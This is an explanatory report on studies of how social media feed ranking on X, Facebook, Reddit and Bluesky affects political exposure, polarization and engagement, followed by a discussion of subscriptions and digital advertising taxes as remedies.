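These re-ranked feeds were drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Polite tweets from the opposing side may have been scarce in that pool, so a real platform might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

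### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effects of turning ranking on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited 4,965 American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

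Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. Some people in each group had to switch and the others kept their existing feed, so the study separately tested switching ranking on and switching it off.

| Effect of the switch, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
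| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and Independents and changed little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare parties reliably.

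Switching the ranking off didn't undo these effects. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so it was probably large enough to detect a change of the same size.

A browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed, which amounts to an audit:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
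| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +22% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | +20% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3% |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect on opinions to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. These activists' posts keep appearing after users return to the chronological feed, unless users unfollow them. To test this, the researchers reconstructed the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

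This could also explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years, so switching the ranking off left them with the friends, pages and groups they had already added.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Those who switched were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, a difference of roughly ten people. The researchers also randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so they can't show that following these accounts changed anyone's mind. Some people may have changed their minds first and followed the accounts afterwards.

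People who choose a chronological feed may also be unusual. They tended to be older and better educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to new content. The explanation also doesn't settle the comparison with Facebook, because Facebook's ranking may have favored one side less.

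### How each kind of balance fared

These studies give different answers depending on what "balanced" means.

Most of the American evidence doesn't support the idea that ranking limits people to posts from their own side. In Milli's audit, the opposing side's share of political tweets rose from 11 to 16 percent with ranking. On X in 2023, conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3 percent in their ranked feeds, so ranking made their feeds slightly less one-sided. For Republicans and Independents, whom Gauthier and colleagues grouped together, the conservative share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. These averages are close to an even split, but they can easily hide many one-sided feeds because they combine two very different groups.

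On Facebook, the result depends on which posts one counts. The ranked feed contained less content from moderate and mixed sources. But *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, by the former Twitter scientist Solomon Messing, cites a supplementary result of the Guess experiment in which ranking also showed people less political content from like-minded sources. This may be partly because ranking showed them less politics in general.

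The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from France. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared what 463 volunteers saw on Twitter with everything the accounts they followed had published. For centre-left users, ranking boosted followed accounts with similar views by 21 percent and reduced right-leaning ones by 31 percent. For centre-right users, it reduced accounts with similar views by 24 percent and boosted those further to the right by 88 percent, but this is weak evidence because the group had only 33 people.

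But more than a third of the tweets that the French volunteers saw came from accounts they didn't follow, and these covered a wider political range. Far-right tweets were about two to four times as common in this group as among tweets from followed accounts. Ranking could therefore narrow the political range in one part of a feed while widening it in another. An audit of followed accounts alone would miss the widening.

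Engagement ranking favoured the right on Twitter in 2020 and again on X in 2023, but the 2023 advantage wasn't uniform. X's ranking reduced the share of news from both sides by a little under 60 percent, with liberal news falling from 8.5 to 3.7 percent of posts and conservative news from 3.2 to 1.3 percent. Liberal activists gained about 25 percent and conservative activists about 31 percent.

None of the studies tested whether ranking favours balanced items. Milli's participants rated each political tweet from far left to far right, and the ranked feed's tweets were further from the centre, but a tweet's distance from the centre doesn't show whether it is fair. The fall in news posts on X is also weak evidence that ranking works against balanced items. Professional reporting is more likely than an activist's post to include opposing views, but plenty of news is one-sided, and nobody checked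 whether ranking cut the fairer articles more than the others.

The findings agree best on hostility. Ranked feeds were more uncivil on Facebook, angrier in Milli's audit and more toxic in the French one.

### Engagement, the owner and the users

A ranking may favour one kind of post because it gets more engagement, because the platform's owner prefers it, or because of what users follow and post. The comparisons above do not separate these three reasons, and only the first fits the argument that advertising causes the problem.

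Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tried to separate these causes using Milli's data. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 similar right-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in their chronological and ranked feeds. Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones, while the Associated Press appeared in 52 chronological feeds and 12 ranked ones.

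Right-leaning accounts gained from ranking, even in Democrats' feeds. A language model classified 30 percent of the average right-leaning account's tweets as "agitating" (stirring up conflict), compared with 22 percent for left-leaning accounts and 12 percent for neutral ones. Since buying Twitter, Musk had replied to or retweeted about 17 percent of the right-leaning accounts and 4 percent of the left-leaning ones.

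Agitating tweets and attention from Musk were both associated with more exposure in the ranked feed. After adjusting for these and other features, Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. They conclude that the ranking may have rewarded behaviour more common on the right rather than conservative politics itself. But left-leaning accounts still lost exposure after these adjustments, so the features don't explain all of the political difference.

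Musk's role is hard to interpret. He could have told engineers to promote accounts he liked, but a reply or retweet from the most prominent person on Twitter would attract engagement even without that. He may also have noticed some accounts because the ranking was already promoting them. His ownership can't explain the right's advantage in 2020, more than two years before he bought the company, although the reasons for that advantage could have changed since.

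The drop in news outlets may have a simpler commercial cause. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts lost more exposure the more they used external links, possibly because the ranking was designed to keep people on Twitter, where they would see its ads. News outlets rely heavily on links, so a penalty on links would hurt liberal and conservative outlets alike, which matches what happened on X that summer. If so, the effort to keep users' attention reduced the amount of news regardless of its politics.

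Engagement also affects ranking. In 2023, posts in X's ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. But this comparison exaggerates the role of engagement, because posts also get more likes when the ranking shows them to more people.

Users' engagement can work against their own values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024. Each user rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then scored how much posts from the accounts they followed expressed those values, and the researchers checked which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

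The ranking tended to favour tradition, obedience to rules and security, and to demote caring and dependability. To compare this with users' priorities, the researchers used a correlation that would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly and −1 if one were the reverse of the other:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
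| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values that the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Posts from the accounts users followed generally matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30, so the mismatch arose when X selected from those posts. In a repeat of the study, the correlation between X's ranking and users' values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The ranking therefore conflicted with Democrats' values both times, while it had little relationship to Republicans' values.

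Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Twitter's published weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If a Democrat replies angrily to a post about strict immigration rules, the ranking may show her more posts like it, and she may reply to those too.

This could help explain why conservative posts were more common in Democrats' ranked feeds. It would also mean ranking can increase exposure to the other side by promoting the posts most likely to start an argument. Such a feed wouldn't be a filter bubble, though a critic could call it hostile or unwanted.

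In the research covered by Stanford HAI's news article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), likes and reposts made up most engagement and went to posts that matched people's values. Only Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values. The article makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The evidence about replies also comes from very few people. The researchers could analyse 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants, and only 6.8 percent of these, or about 65, were replies. They describe the feedback loop as a possibility that still needs a causal test. A direct test would lower the weight on replies for a random group of users, leave the rest of the ranking unchanged and measure whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

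## Experiments that changed what the ranking rewards

Outside researchers can rearrange a feed after X has sent it, although they can't change X's own ranking, such as the weight it puts on replies. A browser extension intercepts the posts, sends their text to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. Language models have made this method far more useful because they can sort posts by content within seconds. Researchers have used it to test feeds that reward something other than engagement and to measure how much less time people spend on them.

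### What a feed could reward instead

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on opposing sides are likely to value. A simple version works out how many people on each side approve of a post and ranks posts by the lower of the two numbers. In this invented example, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans see each post:

| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Total likes | Bridging score |
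|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republicans over a tax bill | 40 | 2 | 42 | 2 |
| Rant about politicians' pay | 18 | 16 | 34 | 16 |
| Balanced explainer on the tax bill | 12 | 10 | 22 | 10 |

Ranking by total likes puts the attack first and the explainer last. The bridging rule moves the explainer above the attack but puts the rant first, because it rewards items that both parties approve of, and those are only sometimes balanced. Even a very unfair rant can do well if both parties dislike its target, while a careful article that annoys both would do badly.

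X already uses a bridging rule for Community Notes, favouring fact-checks that people who usually disagree rate as helpful. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2020 internal Facebook study in which comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be more helpful and respectful than those that appealed to one side.

A new post has no votes yet, so software has to predict them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find each post, and then do the same for an average Democrat. A post counted as bridging if both ratings were at least 3. They didn't systematically check the ratings, so it is unclear how well the ratings match the views of real Republicans and Democrats.

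Other rankings score a post's tone. One that Stray and colleagues tested uses

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "bridging" is an average of qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and "persuasion" covers rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage. An explainer with 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the three measures would score 0.5, while an attack with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 would score −0.4.

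Companies can also rank posts by predicted survey answers, as YouTube does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect. Several had found that the same model's performance varied by subject, such as between cats and politics.

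### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Chenyan Jia and colleagues turned a social science measure of antidemocratic attitudes into a score for ranking posts in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this approach on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

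A language model checked every political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a third of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, or roughly one in ten overall.

The experiment lasted ten days and included 1,256 American users, all of whom normally saw at least some politics. Nothing changed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it gave people extra hostile posts that agreed with their own politics. Each experiment had a control group:

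| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Margin of error for warmth | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts in warmth with about three years of change in American attitudes. The margins of error almost include zero, but the two experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions. The effects on anger had faded by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

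The earlier Facebook experiments changed the order of posts or the mix of sources without affecting polarization. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi said the new result helps explain why, since changing which political side people see often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The participants on X also saw far more politics than the typical Facebook user, so the researchers had more political content to alter. But the extension left polite one-sided posts alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about balance.

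The 2024 version of the paper reported no clear change in time spent or likes. In the final version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked slightly fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog reports that these users engaged with a slightly higher proportion of the posts they saw. They seem to have scrolled less, which matters to a company that is paid for each ad impression.

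Among posts that X's ranking had already selected, hostile political posts didn't get more engagement than moderate ones. This comparison could hide any advantage that hostility has in attracting engagement, because a moderate post may need to be unusually funny or interesting to reach the feed at all. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data from ranked feeds can have this problem.

### Feeds that change what people think others believe

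Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this to give 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), one feed copied the engagement ranking of large platforms and another was chronological. The third used a new ranking that reduced the reach of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive dialogue.

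After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 percent more moral outrage and 57 percent more political posts than the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). These were the largest effects. Across all posts with emotional, moral or group-related content, the increase was 5 percent before the election and 23 percent after it, according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. The new ranking cut such posts by 6 to 7 percent compared with the engagement feed.

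Kellogg Insight describes the fall in toxic posts as a by-product of quieting extreme users, since the software had no specific instruction to moderate content. This seems to conflict with the university's description, in which lowering the chance of toxic posts was part of the design.

Brady mainly wanted to know how people judge the views of those around them. Each week, participants answered questions about what others on their network thought. Those with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They also underestimated how tolerant other users were of toxic posts, which surprised the researchers. Brady suspects that toxic posts attract visible objections, so readers conclude that everyone disapproves. The new ranking made people more accurate about what others found acceptable, but had no clear effect on how much animosity they perceived.

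Participants posted, liked and shared about as much in all three groups. Only 13.6 percent of them engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5 percent accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A ranking based on likes and replies could therefore promote toxic posts to everyone because a small minority engages with them.

After the election, people with the new ranking said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. That is encouraging, but Bluesky's users lean left and many were presumably miserable about the outcome, so they may have especially welcomed a feed with less politics. A company could also earn less from a feed that people enjoy more.

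Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, used a much more artificial feed. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes the full version, published in 2026. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on these topics, read feeds of three posts each and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways:

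- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides
- by how much the posts should improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

Ranking posts by approval from the reader's own side left people more polarized and less accurate than any other method, though readers rated these posts as more insightful. Bridging, which favors posts approved by both sides, increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Ranking for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random and engagement-based feeds.

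The own-side feed is closer to a filter bubble, although the researchers call it "personalized engagement-based ranking". In the audits of Twitter and X, ranked feeds usually gave Americans slightly more content from the opposing side, so the experiment probably exaggerates what real ranking does to beliefs. It still shows a commercial problem, because a company that relied on users' ratings would have picked the feed that misled them most.

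### Five new rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues invited researchers to propose better rankings, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The team tested three of the entries and two rankings of its own, which used a text-scoring tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

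The final sample had 9,386 people. The extension gave 2,729 of them each platform's normal ranking and the rest one of these:

- **Uprank Bridging** put posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but subtracted points for hostility, as in the formula above.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California. It alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts.
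- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that the language model expected both parties to value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 outlets that two ratings services consider reliable, up to 15 percent of the feed. About half came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right.

The researchers measured affective polarization by asking how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends from it. They also asked about good and bad experiences on each platform, such as learning something useful or seeing content that was "bad for the world". The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks where chance is an unlikely explanation:

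| Ranking | Polarization | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The overall fall in polarization was tiny. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40, and on its own this change could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues compare it with the 2.1 points in the experiment on X, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the narrowing here came from people feeling cooler towards their own.

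General trust in other people rose slightly. Well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it didn't measurably change. Even Add News had no detectable effect on news knowledge.

Stray and colleagues had planned from the start to combine the results of all five rankings, which protects them from the accusation that they picked the best result afterwards. But the combined figure is hard to apply, because no company would introduce an average of five different rankings. The individual results are too imprecise to show which ranking is best. Diverse Approval, the purest example of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization.

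The study also had ten main outcomes, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. With a strict correction for this, the fall in polarization would be inconclusive, but the decline in people's experience would still be significant.

The extension didn't work on phones, so the researchers needed people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. Such people were unusual, and the researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find enough of them. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. People with the new rankings were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so drop-out probably didn't create the effects, but those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left.

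Jigsaw helped pay for the study, including the two rankings that used its tool, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Two rankings had a clear effect on polarization, and one of them used Jigsaw's tool. This calls for some caution, though the researchers had registered their outcomes in advance and an academic team built the other ranking.

### What the new feeds would cost

The paper's subtitle promises less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". The changes in use do look small in minutes, but participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers:

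| | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 5.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Change with the new rankings | −0.37 minutes | +0.32 minutes | −0.20 minutes |
| Change in percent | −7% | +11% | −11% |

Across the three sites together, use fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2 percent, which could be due to chance. But no company owns all three, so the combined figure doesn't show what any one company would lose. Use of Facebook fell by 7 percent, not far below the 9 percent drop when researchers hid toxic posts altogether. Losing 7 percent of its ad revenue would cost Meta more than $4 billion a quarter at its 2026 level.

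That figure is probably too high, because it applies a result from heavy desktop users to everyone on all of Meta's apps. It also depends on ad revenue falling in proportion to time spent and on advertisers not paying more for a calmer feed. Even a tenth of it would be a serious objection at a company where staff had to protect "meaningful social interactions" from any material loss.

On X, all the rankings except Diverse Approval seem to have increased use, and people also liked, shared and replied more. This counts against the weak-incentive claim. If X's own ranking had been close to the most profitable one, academics shouldn't have been able to increase use by 11 percent with software they had barely tested on users. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed. X may have been pursuing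 other goals, or its engineers may have missed an improvement.

None of the rankings directly rewarded balanced items, but Add News and Challenging Stereotypes came closest to balanced exposure because both deliberately drew on the left and the right. Both also made people's reported experiences worse. Challenging Stereotypes reduced time on Facebook by about 8 percent but increased time on X, leaving total time across the three sites roughly unchanged. A company that tracks whether users come back would worry about the worse reported experiences even if total time held up.

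Users may have disliked something other than the balance. Both rankings inserted posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow, and political news is often unpleasant. A fairer test would compare the added posts with an equal number of one-sided posts from equally unfamiliar accounts.

### When creators start to adapt

Stray and colleagues expect polarization would fall more if a whole platform adopted their rankings. The change would reach phones, less polarized users would share fewer polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. The last effect is plausible, since parties and newspapers appear to have adjusted to Facebook's changes in 2018 and 2022.

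Creators could also learn to score higher without writing better posts. The team originally included a measure of "nuance" but dropped it because it mostly detected long comments. On a real platform, writers would soon have learned to pad their posts. Measures of compassion or reasoning may have similar weaknesses, and anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a partisan attack in a thoughtful tone.

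Actual approval from both sides is harder to fake than a pleasant style. But creators could still aim for easy agreement, as in the rant about politicians' pay, or avoid politics.

The commercial cost could rise or fall. If hostile posts no longer reached many people, creators would make fewer of them, and users who wanted them might spend more time on rival sites, as people did in the toxicity experiment. But better posts might attract people who had given up on social media, an effect that an experiment on existing users can't detect.

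### Why companies haven't switched

Companies already use some of these ideas. Most of the platforms at the workshop gave substantial weight to measures of quality, and Facebook has used approval from diverse groups to rank comments. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Stray said that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. But the main feeds still rely mostly on engagement.

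One reason is that companies often judge a change too early. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. A company that looked only at the first two weeks would probably have rejected the change.

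Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms took even longer to show that the terms were beneficial. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years, especially when nobody can be sure what will work by then.

Companies also keep results like these secret from competitors. Stray said that smaller platforms don't run such large experiments and newer ones lack the big companies' years of experience, so some may not know that better quality can increase retention. This explanation fits clickbait better than one-sided politics, because most of the evidence on retention concerns low-quality content that people regret seeing.

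Political bridging also requires the company to decide which groups count as opposing sides and to estimate which side each user belongs to. Democrats and Republicans are the obvious choice in the United States, but in a country with six parties, the ranking's results could depend heavily on how engineers group them, and any party that lost reach could blame the company. Moving posts instead of deleting them may reduce the controversy. Jia emphasized this distinction when discussing the experiment on X with Northeastern University, saying, "We didn't remove anything."

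Stray's colleagues are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose rankings like these. They don't have to persuade a large company to adopt them, but Stray told Hendrix that most of the controls platforms already offer are used by only about 1 or 2 percent of users.

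## Subscriptions, taxes and laws as remedies

Companies have been slow to change their rankings on their own, so some economists want to change how these companies earn money. They hope that a platform funded by subscriptions would have less reason to keep people scrolling and could afford to offer a calmer feed. Other proposals keep the ads but regulate the feed, by requiring platforms to show opposing views or letting users switch the ranking off.

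### How much people mind ads

A subscription platform has to persuade people to pay for something they now get for free. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ads bother people. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension. For six weeks the extension only collected data, and then it hid most ads from one group for about nineteen weeks. A second group saw as many ads as before, but the extension replaced many of them with ads that Facebook had picked for other people. Each group had its own control group.

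Ads normally made up about 13 percent of the feed. Hiding them cut the ad load people experienced by 82 percent, but over the first six weeks they viewed only 9 percent more posts and comments and spent only 6 percent more time on Facebook. The increase in time could be chance in the main analysis, although it was clearer in versions that gave less weight to a few extremely heavy users. Dividing one change by the other gives the elasticity, a measure of how strongly use responds to ads:

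elasticity = 6% ÷ −82% ≈ −0.07

If this holds for small changes too, increasing the ad load by 10 percent would reduce the time people spend on Facebook by less than 1 percent. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but a nine-year experiment inside Facebook, which removed ads for a random 0.5 percent of users, produced a similar figure of 0.09.

People reacted more to seeing irrelevant ads than to seeing no ads. Those who saw ads meant for other people clicked on fewer ads and spent 13 percent less time on Facebook over the full nineteen weeks. A law that banned targeting but allowed ads might therefore make feeds less attractive without making them fairer.

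Facebook also seems to set different ad loads for different users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that differences between users accounted for about two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load. People with many friends saw fewer ads, which makes sense if their leaving would make the site less interesting for others.

The researchers then simulated a Facebook that charged a fee and carried no ads. Its profits were about the same as with ads, but users were worse off overall, because many left instead of paying and the site became less useful to those who stayed. In another simulation, users could choose between the ordinary version and a paid one without ads, as Meta now offers in Europe. About 17 percent chose to pay, and profits and use hardly changed.

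However, nobody in the experiment faced a fee. The researchers asked people how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks, then multiplied the answers by 0.05 to estimate what they would pay to keep it. Someone who wanted $100 was therefore counted as willing to pay $5. The multiplier comes from earlier research, and people do usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the finding that users respond more to fees than to ads depends heavily on that number.

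The simulations also assume that the posts stay the same, which critics of advertising dispute. They therefore leave out gains like the one in the earlier invented example, where a user gained 6 cents a session because a subscription gave the company a reason to offer a calmer feed. The study is good evidence that ads are a cheap way to charge people for the Facebook they already have, but it doesn't test whether a subscription would give them a better one.

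### Why a subscription platform might still chase engagement

A company that relies on subscriptions needs people to renew, and frequent users are presumably more likely to renew. Engagement would also still be the easiest thing to measure. If leaders already care most about retention, as Cunningham argues, switching to subscriptions might change their goals less than critics expect.

Existing paid versions of platforms mostly remove the ads and keep the ranking. YouTube Premium subscribers still get recommendations from YouTube's software. If only 17 percent of users pay, a company has little reason to build a separate ranking for subscribers, and even less to redesign everyone's feed around what subscribers want.

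The European newspaper study found that emotional, us-versus-them articles reduced subscriptions, which is encouraging. But that newspaper marketed itself as covering both sides. A social media platform might attract paying customers who want one-sided content, as in the model by Liu and colleagues, where only the more extreme users pay to join.

The price could also be a problem. Meta's ad revenue of about 18 cents per daily user per day comes to roughly $5.50 a month. If a fee drove away 60 of every 100 users, the remaining 40 would each have to pay about $13.70 a month to replace the money, and they would be paying for a site with less than half its former members.

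Video streaming services that once relied on subscriptions have moved in the other direction, adding cheaper versions with ads. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that by 2025 these versions accounted for 46 percent of subscriptions at services that offered plans both with and without ads.

### Taxing digital advertising

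Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and their co-authors are much more critical of advertising than Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team, because they assume that ads mislead some users. In their model, an ad leaves a user with a good or bad impression of a product. Products that suit the user usually make a good impression, but some unsuitable products do too. "Sophisticated" users know how often this happens, while "naive" users underestimate it.

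Suppose a product suits 30 percent of people. Its ad impresses 90 percent of those it suits and 50 percent of those it doesn't. A sophisticated user who is impressed by the ad concludes there is a 44 percent chance the product suits her. A naive user who is equally impressed, but thinks the ad would impress only 10 percent of the people the product doesn't suit, puts the chance at 79 percent. Naive users therefore buy too much, the seller raises the price, and sophisticated users pay the higher price too. In the simplest version of the model, both kinds of user end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

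Competition between platforms doesn't solve this. Rivals would undercut each other's subscription fees until the fees yielded no profit, but they could still make money from ads, because naive users overrate how informative ads are and so put up with heavy advertising.

A flat tax on ad revenue can change the business model if the rate is high enough. In this invented example, a platform can earn $10 per user from ads or $7 from subscriptions:

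| Tax on ad revenue | Left from ads | Left from subscriptions | What the platform chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $7 | Ads |
| 20% | $8 | $7 | Ads |
| 50% | $5 | $7 | Subscriptions |

The platform switches to subscriptions when the ad tax reaches 30 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a high enough tax rate improves welfare in their model, but they don't estimate what that rate would be in practice. They prefer a free platform with a moderate number of ads to a subscription platform. A government could in theory achieve this by taxing only the ads above a certain level and subsidising platforms that charge no fee, but it would need far more information than any tax office has.

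In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson recommended a flat 50 percent tax on a company's annual digital ad revenue above $500 million, starting with revenue earned in the US. Subscription income would be exempt. The tax would apply to revenue rather than profits because companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. Acemoglu and Johnson say the purpose is "to fundamentally alter the business model of online platforms", not to raise money.

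Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, had suggested a different digital ad tax in 2019. According to *Romer's Progressive Tax on Digital Advertising*, he wanted to give the dominant platforms a reason to shrink, split up or abandon targeted ads. In his 2021 version, which Brookings summarises, companies would pay nothing on their first $5 billion of digital ad revenue and rising rates above that. Acemoglu and Johnson put Facebook and Google's top rate at around 60 percent and the two companies' average rate at 30 to 40 percent. Romer doubted that antitrust law would be enough, and in Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Should Tax Digital Advertising* (2021) he warned that such firms can capture government.

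The two taxes reward different responses. Suppose a company with $20 billion of US ad revenue splits into five equal parts:

| | Romer's tax | Acemoglu and Johnson's tax |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $20 billion | Rising rates on $15 billion | $9.75 billion |
| Five companies with $4 billion each | Nothing | $8.75 billion in total |

Romer's tax gives the owners a strong reason to break the company up, but the five new companies could all keep selling ads and ranking by engagement. Acemoglu and Johnson, whose own tax gives owners little reason to split a company, think a breakup would achieve little because smaller companies with the same business model would do the same damage.

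Neither tax changes ranking much unless a company gives up advertising. In the earlier example, the provocative feed earned 18.5 cents a session from ads and the calm one 16.8 cents. A 50 percent tax leaves 9.3 cents and 8.4 cents, so the provocative feed still earns more. The tax could even lower quality. If a company spends $1 on better moderation and gets $1.50 of extra ad revenue, it makes a profit. After the tax, that $1 brings in only 75 cents, so the company has a reason to stop spending it.

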